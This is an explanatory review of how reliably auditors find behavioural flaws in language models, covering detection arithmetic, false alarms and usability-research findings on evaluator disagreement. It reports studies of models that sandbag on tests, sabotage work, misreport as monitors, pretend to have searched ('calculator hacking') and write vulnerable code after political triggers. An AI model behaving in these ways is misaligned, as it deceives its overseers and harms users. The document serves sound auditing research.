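# How reliably people find a language model's behavioral flaws in short conversations

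## What it means to find a flaw by talking to a model

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer people helpfully. The resulting models, in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can converse about nearly anything. Developers don't write out a model's behavior as rules, so nobody can look up how it will treat a customer who is wrong but confident. People have to talk to it to find out. Launch teams do this before a release, as do outside testers under contract and ordinary users. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed mostly technical volunteers and found that 82% had judged a model this way.

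An auditor is someone who talks to a model, or reads its transcripts, to find its flaws. In unstructured probing, the auditor decides along the way what to ask and how to judge the replies, whereas in structured evaluation, the testers fix the prompts, the number of tries and the scoring rules in advance. Both methods are used to find behavioral flaws, which are undesired tendencies that a model shows repeatedly, either always or under some condition.

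### Why one bad answer is not enough

The same question need not get the same answer twice. A model builds its reply piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a refusal on some tries and partial or full compliance on others, or some other mixture of the three. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. (A bit of this is noise from the grader, which was itself a language model.)

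Larger models also give different results across identical runs, and the tester can't always turn this variation off. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service no longer accepts a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.8, and attributes the differences between its own identical runs to the computing infrastructure. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), the model MiniMax-M2 attempted the same programming contests three times and earned an average rating of 1832 on the first run and 1483 on the third.

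An auditor who gets one of those three full answers about the copyrighted passage learns that the model sometimes answers in full. Whether that is a flaw depends on how often it happens, and the auditor can tell very little about that from one try.

This distinction mattered in August 2024 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, where 495 hackers competed for cash by reporting flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports. Reviewers returned most of them at the first stage, most often because the report demonstrated a known way of failing but gave no evidence of a systematic flaw (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). One demonstration is enough to establish a flaw in ordinary software, but language models are already expected to fail occasionally, so a single failure doesn't show that the problem is systematic.

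### Three kinds of flaw

Some flaws show in almost every reply. For example, a writing assistant might flatter users so habitually that it praises a shopping list for being concise. Anyone paying attention would notice this within five minutes of talking to it.

Other flaws are conditional, appearing only with a particular topic, user or setting. Imagine a careers assistant that comments fairly on cover letters, except that it praises any letter from an employee of one company, Halden Freight. A thousand conversations with other users would not reveal the flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have flaws of both kinds, including a model that always flatters and one that gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

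The third sort of flaw is visible only across many conversations. Suppose a tutoring model misses one grammatical error in ten for most pupils and one in eight for pupils who write like second-language speakers. Every tutor misses some errors, so even a brilliant auditor couldn't spot this flaw in a single transcript. Real models may well have had a similar flaw. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found worse performance for users with less education or weaker English, in models that companies have since replaced.

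Measuring flaws like this takes more replies than any conversation can supply. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) collected 495,936 replies from 24 models to requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. Refusal rates for targets on the American side and targets on the Chinese side differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, but the tilt was statistically detectable, with models more readily helping to weaken a party on the American side. Showing that there is no gap takes just as much work. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI rated 100,000 replies and found that the largest quality difference between racial groups was 0.15%, which was not significant. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) expect the same difficulty with a model that deliberately does slightly poor work, because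 its lapses would look like honest mistakes. Auditors might have to study its average performance instead of transcripts.

A flaw can be more likely after a particular trigger and still appear only some of the time. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to write code, and sometimes added irrelevant political details to the request. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* is a vendor's own research. If the figures are right, an auditor who guessed the trigger exactly and tried it once would still get code without the severe flaw nearly three times in four, and one who never mentioned Tibet would get vulnerable code about one time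 in five.

### Four steps, and how each one fails

To find the careers assistant's favoritism, an auditor has to provoke it, notice it, recognize it as systematic and report it convincingly. She can fail at any step. Even if she is observant and patient, she may never mention Halden Freight. She may mention it, see the assistant praise a dull letter, and conclude that the letter was better than she remembered. She may find the praise odd but attribute it to chance. Or she may recognize the pattern but send the launch team only one screenshot, and they may answer that one odd reply proves nothing.

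Radiology researchers have already divided detection into stages in a similar way. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist's eyes never settled on the nodule. In another 25%, they settled there for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to pick it out from the background. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked longer but still made the wrong decision. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds cases where the radiologist identified the abnormality but the report didn't make the point clear to the clinician. The percentages surely don't carry over to language models, because an auditor has to include a conditional flaw's trigger before the flaw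 can appear in the transcript, while a nodule is already on the X-ray.

The later steps do fail for language models, though. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), crowd workers (people paid per task through an online platform) rated their satisfaction with replies whose quality the researchers had varied. One experiment found no significant link between quality and satisfaction, but it may have used too few questions to detect one, and the other experiment did find a link. This is evidence that people can overlook a flaw in front of them, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

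Investigators can miss a flaw even when the behavior is described to them in plain words. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model that grows drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. AI investigators received summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Evidence can also be left out of the final report. In a study by Treutlein and colleagues, an automated auditor produced transcripts with clear sabotage from three models. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but omitted it from its overall reports on two of the models. A human who read the highest-scoring transcripts found the omitted sabotage.

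Convincing other people that a flaw exists is a separate skill from finding it. One security engineer at DEF CON began by submitting single prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards, and was frustrated when the reviewers didn't accept them as sufficient evidence. After several discussions with them, he built systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350. Most auditors have no reviewers to coach them. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that even experienced researchers struggle to figure out where to send a report.

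### Hit rate and false alarm

The hit rate is the share of existing flaws, or of flawed models, that an auditor finds. A false alarm is a report of a flaw that the model does not have, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that the auditor flags as flawed. A hit rate alone means little, because an auditor who calls every model flawed would score 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity. In the notation of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, it is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means the auditor is guessing. Suppose two auditors both have a hit rate of 80%, but the first flags 10% of clean models and the second flags 60%. Their *d′*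 values are about 2.1 and 0.6. If each auditor tests 100 models, ten of them flawed, both find eight of the flawed ones. The first also flags nine clean models, so about half of her flags are correct. The second flags 54 clean models, so only about one in eight of his flags is correct.

Real audits can do worse than guessing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they performed below their real ability when tested. In the first phase, the team caught one of the two and flagged all three benign models. Tossing a coin for each model would, on average, have caught as many sandbaggers with half the false alarms. Five models are far too few to estimate a rate, but reporting only that the team found one of two would have hidden the three false alarms.

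Many studies cannot compute a false-alarm rate because they include no clean models or don't penalize wrong guesses. In *AuditBench*, for example, the AI investigators submit ten predictions about each model and succeed if at least one is right.

Ordinary variation in a model's answers can be mistaken for a flaw. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while merely paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. Swapping "he" for "she" is a sensible test, but an auditor who sees a new diagnosis and reports sexism may have seen only this ordinary variation. The remedy is to measure that variation first. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which found no such bias across 24 model configurations on a narrow task, proposes that audits use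 paired cases and several names per group, and that they report both the amount of ordinary variation and the smallest effect they could have detected.

### Four dimensions of structure

Tests between free chat and a fixed test suite differ in at least four ways: how much time the auditor has, how specific the instructions are, whether the prompts are fixed, and whether the scoring is fixed. These can easily vary independently. Itzhak and colleagues describe informal testers as choosing both what to ask and how to judge, but a study could fix the prompts and let testers judge the answers, or let testers write the prompts and fix the scoring. A pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, produced both expert annotators' judgments and the testers' own perceptions.

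DEF CON's 2023 and 2024 events had nearly the same name but different focuses. At the 2023 event, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes with a model and a list of challenges, such as finding credit card information, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, contrasts that search for one-off prompts with the 2024 event, which focused on the process of reporting flaws in a single model.

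| Exercise | Time | Instructions | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user trying out a new model | Minutes or hours | None | The user's own | The user's impression |
| DEF CON 2024 | Two days | Little direction | Participants' own | Reviewers with a rubric |
| First phase of Taylor and colleagues' game | 160 person-hours | Find the sandbagging models | The team's choice, plus supplied test results | A referee with set thresholds |
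| *PowerBench* | No human conversation | Fixed protocol | 20,664 fixed requests per model | One automated judge with one definition of refusal |

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes one of the most structured methods, in which auditors define good service and choose the number of queries and repeats before collecting the replies they will judge.

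Whether testing is brief and whether it is unstructured are therefore separate questions. The 2023 hackers had little time and a set task, while the sandbagging team had weeks of labor and chose its own methods. Yet studies often vary both at once, comparing an hour of free chat with a long program of fixed tests. If the tests find more flaws, we can't tell from this comparison whether the reason is the fixed prompts or just the extra hours.

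### The ground-truth problem

Scoring an auditor requires knowing which flaws the model has, and nobody has a complete list for a deployed model. If an auditor reports six flaws, the model might have seven or seventy, and some of the six might not be real.

Each line of research deals differently with not knowing which flaws there are to find. Researchers using probability theory assume a rate for the flaw and calculate what a few conversations would show. Usability researchers compare evaluators with one another, or with the pooled list of everything that anyone found. Researchers plant the flaw in advance in auditing games, in audits that AI investigators repeat many times, and in experiments on ordinary users, where the flaw is a bias. Red-teaming comparisons, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, count the replies that raters accept as bad but have no total to compare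 that count with. Side-by-side tests measure one method's findings against another's. Cases from deployed models rely on hindsight, so they include only the flaws that eventually came out.

Planting flaws comes closest to a solution, but a model can also have flaws that no one planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, so an investigator can report a real flaw and get no credit for it. Treutlein and colleagues had the same problem with a supposedly benign model, which gave a clearly false and misleading report when they used it as a monitor.

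## How often a flaw shows itself in a few conversations

Suppose that a flaw appears in a fixed share *p* of a model's conversations. A single conversation misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent of one another, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the auditor sees it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Usability researchers fit the same formula to the problems that people find in software.

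Suppose a model invents a quotation in 2% of conversations, and an auditor holds 30 conversations with it in an afternoon. Her chance of encountering an invented quotation is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so she will more likely than not miss the flaw.

Even that assumes she recognizes an invented quotation when she sees one. Invented quotations look a lot like real ones. If she catches 40% of them, her chance of spotting one in each conversation is only 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4), and her overall chance falls to 1 − 0.992³⁰, about 21%. One sighting may not persuade anybody that the problem is systematic, and even an auditor who recognizes every invented quotation has only a 12% chance of seeing two or more in 30 conversations.

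To have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, she needs 149 conversations, the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is at most 0.05. If she catches only 40% of the quotations, she needs 373. At ten minutes per conversation, that's about 25 hours in the first case and 62 in the second.

| Share of conversations with the flaw | Chance of seeing it in 30 | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
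| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

Some real flaws have values of *p* well below the lowest in this table. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic. Per 100,000 replies, they counted about 110 with disallowed sexual content, 63 with harassment, and 35 with "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. At the rate for calculator hacking, someone who reads 30 ordinary replies has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 8,500 for a 95% chance. These rates are averages over all kinds of requests, so an auditor who kept asking for sums would presumably find calculator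 hacking much sooner.

### What a clean run rules out

An auditor who has seen nothing wrong in *n* conversations can solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the flaw rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

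An auditor who finds no sign of a flaw in 30 conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 10%. Even if a flaw occurs in one conversation in twenty, all 30 would be clean about a fifth of the time. If she recognizes only 40% of the instances she sees, the 10% limit applies only to instances she would recognize, so the true rate could be nearly one in four.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful reply to any of them probably gives harmful replies to fewer than 0.57% of similar requests, or one in 174. But a model that gives a harmful reply to one request in a thousand would still give none across all 520 prompts about 59% of the time.

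The rule covers one flaw, which the auditor must name beforehand, but in free conversation she is usually watching for anything odd. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in reliability engineering, where people monitor many possible failures and often see none of them. One simple correction is to divide the 5% allowance for error equally among the possible flaws. With ten flaws, each gets 0.5%, and 30 conversations that show none of them rule out only rates above about 16% for each.

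### Guessing the trigger

An auditor who sees no flaw can also draw conclusions only about the kind of conversation she held. Thirty exchanges about recipes, for example, put no upper bound on how often the flaw appears when someone mentions Halden Freight.

Suppose that 1% of the careers assistant's conversations involve a letter from a Halden Freight employee, and that the assistant overpraises 80% of those letters. The flaw then appears in a random conversation with probability 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. An auditor has a 21% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 random conversations, and needs 373 to have a 95% chance. If she already suspects that Halden Freight triggers the flaw and tests with such letters, she has an 80% chance of seeing it in one conversation and a 96% chance in two.

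If she spends the afternoon on 30 employers she has some reason to suspect, with one letter each, her chance of seeing the flaw is 80% of the chance that Halden Freight is on her list. This works better than random conversations if the list has more than a 27% chance of including Halden Freight. If a user's complaint raises that chance to 60%, her chance of seeing the flaw is 48%. Doubling the random conversations to 60 would give her only a 38% chance.

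This is why a good hypothesis can help more than a larger number of conversations. That conclusion rests only on arithmetic, but repeated audits by AI investigators have measured how often auditors actually find conditional flaws.

How often a model shows a flaw can depend on how a request is worded, even when the topic stays the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would answer the original harmfully about one time in a million, but would answer one of the rewordings harmfully 19% of the time. That was the highest of the 25 estimates, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but an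 auditor who had tried only the original would have had every reason to think the topic was safe.

### Similar prompts count for less

The detection formula treats conversations as independent, but in free chat they rarely are. An auditor who gets an interesting answer asks about it again in slightly different words, so her 30 conversations may cover only three topics.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in clusters of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the effective number of prompts is

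*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With three topics, ten prompts on each and ρ = 0.1, the thirty prompts give about as much information as 16 independent prompts. With ρ = 0.5, they give as much as between five and six. Kaur notes that using these numbers in the detection formula gives only a first approximation, but similar prompts certainly make a flawed model more likely to have a clean run.

Kaur is stricter when an auditor chooses each question based on the last answer. A hundred such probes count as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed. Adding probes makes a trial more likely to find something, but it doesn't replace running more trials.

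The consistency of a model's results depends on whether the auditor repeats a question or rewords it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when the standard was four correct tries on all four variants. Someone who asked each question once would nearly always have seen a correct answer, and would not have discovered that the models were unreliable on about one group in seven.

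The 86% is higher than the roughly 61% expected if sixteen tries each succeeded independently 97% of the time. The models did better because their failures clustered on particular questions, some of which a model got wrong on all six tries. Failures were only weakly correlated across the variants in a group (between 0.09 and 0.20 among the twelve best models), and most groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. An auditor would therefore have learned more by rewording a question than by repeating it.

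Single tries also understate differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points under the stricter standard, partly because it refused some harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made some model fail, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Most of the errors were misreadings of images, which are very different from sycophancy or favoritism.

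A few tries can also miss safety failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each prompt to a model 100 times. About 5.5% of the replies were failures at temperature zero, and about 7.6% at temperature one. If every prompt had a 5.5% failure rate, three tries of any one prompt would produce no failures 84% of the time.

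### Differences in averages

An auditor who had all the right topics and wordings would still miss some flaws. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 75%. If she asks each version 30 questions, she should expect about 24 right answers from the old one and 22 or 23 from the new one. By chance, the new version would do at least as well as the old one more than a third of the time.

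Anyone planning a proper test has to choose two error rates first. A common choice is that the test should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (the significance level), and should detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time (the power). On the normal curve these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of questions for each version is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

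The two products in the middle reflect how much each version's score varies by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. The tutoring model misses one error in ten for some pupils and one in eight for others, and detecting that gap takes about 2,500 pupil errors from each group by the same formula. Giving both versions of a model the same questions reduces the number needed, because neither version can get an easier set, but the number is still above thirty.

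Professional test suites have this problem too. Kaur calculates that telling a 1% rate of harmful replies from a 0.5% rate, on the same terms, takes about 4,670 prompts per model. The largest of the eight suites in that review has 2,100 prompts.

### Estimating rare behavior from fewer samples

Waiting for sightings is a slow way to measure something rare, and several groups have looked for ways to learn more from each sample.

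One way to estimate how often a model shows a rare flaw is to sample from a less safe version of the model. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. Its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. To avoid drawing that many samples, they adjusted the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version and sampled from that instead. They then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the unsafe version, so a reply that the unsafe version was 100 times more likely to write counted as one hundredth of a reply.

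This method, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It worked for both sycophancy and harmful requests. However, it requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which most outside auditors don't have for commercial models.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the riskiest test queries. In their version of the detection formula, each query has its own probability of a bad reply, so the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and a few queries often account for most of the risk. They estimate the probability for each test query, then extend the trend among the ten highest to predict the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

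Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and both sets of queries came from the same source, whereas real users' queries would come from a different one. An auditor in a chat window couldn't apply the forecasting method directly, because it needs a probability and she sees only whether a reply is good or bad.

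In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of severe behavior from a model's replies alone. They generate random prompts, keep the ones with the most extreme replies, search near those for prompts that produce worse replies, and repeat. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the severe behavior. If each of three stages kept a tenth of the prompts, the probability would be one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

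But Eshra and colleagues studied overlong and repetitive replies, where each prompt gets a score and the search can use those scores to find prompts that score higher. It's hard to see what could guide the search in the careers assistant, which treats every employer but one normally. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used a very large, realistic sample. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off before a reply, had an unreleased model write that reply, and graded the result. Their forecasts of how often a behavior would appear after release were off by a median factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found in 35 after release.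 They attribute this mainly to differences between the test setup and the live product.

Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. Even at full scale, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for those.

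### What an alarm is worth

All of these calculations assume that a flaw or a difference exists. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and she sometimes raises false alarms. Suppose one model in ten has a certain flaw, and she flags 45% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw, and a tester flags 45 of them along with 180 of the 900 models without it. Only 45 of her 225 flags are correct, so a flag raises the probability that a model has the flaw from 10% to 20%. Of the 775 models she doesn't flag, 55 have the flaw, so finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 7%. A launch team that releases a model because she found nothing is therefore relying on weak evidence.

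This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 45/20 or 2.25, which raises them from 1:9 to 1:4 (20%). If a second auditor with the same rates also raised the alarm, the probability would rise to 36%, provided the two auditors err independently. That is doubtful if they try the same things and have the same suspicions.

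Whether she should reduce her false alarms or catch more flaws depends on what the team wants from her. If she cut her false alarm rate to 2%, perhaps by retrying every odd result before reporting it, the chance of a flaw would be 71% after an alarm and still about 6% after a clean session. If she instead doubled her hit rate to 90% and her false alarm rate stayed the same, the chance would be only 33% after an alarm, but it would fall to 1.4% after a clean session.

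Frequent false alarms also make a clean result less informative. Kaur compares two imaginary procedures that both flag 90% of unsafe models. The first also flags 10% of acceptable models, and the second flags 85%. If one model in ten is flawed, as before, a clean result from the first procedure lowers the probability of a flaw to about 1%. The second lowers it only to about 7%, which is no lower than after a clean result from the auditor with the 45% hit rate.

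Red-teamers often publish the share of their attacks that succeed, but you can't tell these two procedures apart from that share. Kaur proposes running the procedure on a reference model known to have the flaw and counting how often it finds the flaw. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known not to have the flaw.

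## What usability research found about individual evaluators

Since 1990, usability researchers have tested human evaluators in roughly the way Kaur wants to test red-teamers. They give many people the same piece of software, ask each of them to write down its problems, and score the answers against a list of known problems. Each person works alone for an hour or two with a good deal of freedom about where to look, much like someone on a launch team spending an afternoon with a chatbot. The difference is that an interface has a limited number of screens, so researchers can list most of its problems.

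Usability researchers have mainly studied two methods. In heuristic evaluation, someone inspects an interface without users and judges it against a few general principles, or heuristics, such as "speak the user's language" and "prevent errors". In think-aloud testing, users attempt set tasks while saying what they are thinking, and an evaluator watches them, live or on video, and notes where they have trouble. Heuristic evaluation is closer to unstructured probing, because the evaluator chooses what to examine. Watching recorded sessions is more like reading transcripts of someone else's conversations.

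### Lone inspectors and pooled lists

For *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) ran four experiments with people who were not usability experts. The students among them had attended a lecture on nine heuristics. Each person wrote a report on an interface, and the researchers gave credit for any known problem the report mentioned, even if the description was incomplete.

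| System | Evaluators | Known problems | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledata, an information service, shown as ten screenshots | 37 computer science students | 52 | 51% |
| Mantel, an invented telephone directory, described on one page | 77 readers of a Danish computer magazine | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a bank's automated phone line | 34 computer science students | 48 | 26% |
| Transport, a bus company's automated phone line | The same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

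Some problems were much easier to notice than others. Almost all the evaluators (95%) noticed that Mantel erased the phone number a user had typed before it showed whose number it was. But only 12% noticed that the Transport line arranged some of its information by the company's internal departments instead of by bus number, which is what callers know. Nielsen and Molich think the phone lines were especially hard to evaluate because a spoken message is gone once the caller has heard it. An auditor with a chat transcript doesn't have this problem because they can reread it.

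Good evaluators missed some of the problems that weak ones found. They overlooked easy problems, and weak evaluators sometimes found hard ones. Individual evaluators were also inconsistent. The students' scores on one phone line accounted for only a third of the variation in their scores on the other, although the two systems were very similar. This evidence comes from one group of students, but it is a reason for a launch team to be wary of always relying on the tester who did best last time.

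Pooling evaluators' reports uncovers many more problems because people miss different things. Nielsen and Molich drew thousands of random groups from their evaluators and counted a problem as found if anyone in the group had reported it. They concluded that five evaluators should find about two thirds of the problems, and groups of five found more than half even for Transport. The gains tailed off at around ten evaluators. They recommend that evaluators work separately and compare notes only afterward, since people who inspect a system together may steer one another toward the same problems.

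These groups were hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that someone reads all the reports and recognizes every real problem in them. Nielsen and Molich consider this assumption reasonable because most interface problems are obvious once pointed out.

Nielsen and Molich listed the known problems in each system, then added those that the evaluators found and they had missed. The percentages are therefore shares of the problems that the researchers or evaluators found, which may not be all the problems that existed. But at least 34 people inspected each system, so a major problem is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

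### The evaluator effect

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyze the same four videotaped test sessions. All four had the same evidence, so they could differ only in what they noticed, what they recognized as a problem and what they chose to report. Nielsen and Molich's evaluators could also disagree because they had looked in different places.

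The four evaluators reported 93 problems in total. All four found 20% of these, while 46% were each found by only one evaluator. The average evaluator therefore found between 49% and 57% of the problems.

Evaluators detected severe problems more consistently. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, a two-page account of the same study, reports that 41% of the severe problems were detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. But the evaluators didn't agree on which problems were severe. Each picked the ten worst from the full list of 93, and no problem appeared in all four selections. Eleven problems appeared in more than one selection, and four of those had been detected by only one or two evaluators.

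The usual measure of this evaluator effect is any-two agreement, which is the number of problems that both evaluators in a pair report, divided by the number that at least one of them reports, averaged over all pairs. If one evaluator reports 14 problems, another reports 17, and 10 are the same, their agreement is 10/21, or 48%.

Good evaluators can still have low agreement. Suppose two people each find half of the problems independently, and all the problems are equally easy to find. They will have a quarter of the problems in common and find three quarters between them, so their agreement will be only 33%.

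Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, *The evaluator effect* (2003), found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, on both cosmetic and severe problems, and in both simple and complex systems. The review covered three evaluation methods, including cognitive walkthroughs, a strict procedure in which the evaluator works through a task step by step and asks whether a user would know what to do. None of the three did consistently better than the others.

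A strict procedure does not by itself make evaluators agree. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement to vagueness that remained in all three methods. Evaluators try different tasks when users' goals are unspecified, become anchored when the procedure is loose, and can count anything as a usability problem when the term is undefined. An auditor in free conversation with a language model usually faces all three kinds of vagueness.

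Later estimates fall in a similar range. Sauro collected 33 of them in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median agreement of 27%, with a range of 4% to 75%. The median was 59% for studies in which evaluators watched the same users. That figure was probably too high, because three of the nine estimates came from a single paper with only five videos across three products and two evaluators per product. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues added two estimates from a newer study, and the average for studies of this kind came to 48%.

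Sauro and colleagues also ran a study in which four researchers watched 16 recordings of people looking for a flight on an airline's website. Together, the researchers found 38 problems. Of these, 47% were found by only one researcher and 18% by all four, which is close to the result from 1998. Agreement among the researchers was 41%.

### The CUE studies

The Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE) studies mostly left open what a real client would leave open, whereas each of these experiments fixed some part of it. In CUE studies, organizations that do usability work evaluate the same product and then share their results at a workshop (Molich, 2010). Molich, the Danish consultant who developed heuristic evaluation with Nielsen, began the series. People Nerds, a publication for user researchers, counts ten studies between 1998 and 2018.

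In CUE-1, four teams evaluated a calendar program and reported 162 problems. Only one problem appeared in all four reports, and Sauro puts the any-two agreement, the average overlap between two teams' findings, at about 4%. The teams generally chose their own methods, tasks and test users, so this figure is weak evidence of how observant they were, but it does indicate how different a client's report might have been if another team had done the evaluation.

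In CUE-4, 17 leading teams evaluated the booking site of a New York hotel. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, reduced the teams' roughly 600 reports to 145 distinct problems. Only one team reported each of 54 problems, and no problem was reported by every team. Forty-nine problems were judged by at least one team to be serious enough to make a user fail at the task, 31 of them by only one team. The organizers had asked for no more than 50 reports per team, and seven teams stopped at or just below that limit, so some teams may have left out problems they saw.

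*What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) reports on CUE-9, in which 19 experienced professionals analyzed recorded sessions with five users. Nine of them watched the same sessions with a moderator present, and each reported on average 33% of the problems that the nine found between them. The other ten watched the same sessions without a moderator and averaged 32% of the problems their group found. Among problems that at least one person called critical or serious, the averages were 50% with a moderator and 40% without. The evaluators also disagreed about severity. For about a quarter to a third of the problems that several people reported, one person chose a rating of critical and another chose minor.

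If this were an audit of a language model, the launch team might hear that the model has a critical flaw, a trivial one or none, depending on which professional it hired.

### What expertise adds

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared three groups of evaluators on a printed phone dialogue in which a bank customer tries to transfer $1,000. The system makes her enter the amount in cents, and it tells her she does not have access to the function only after she has entered and confirmed everything.

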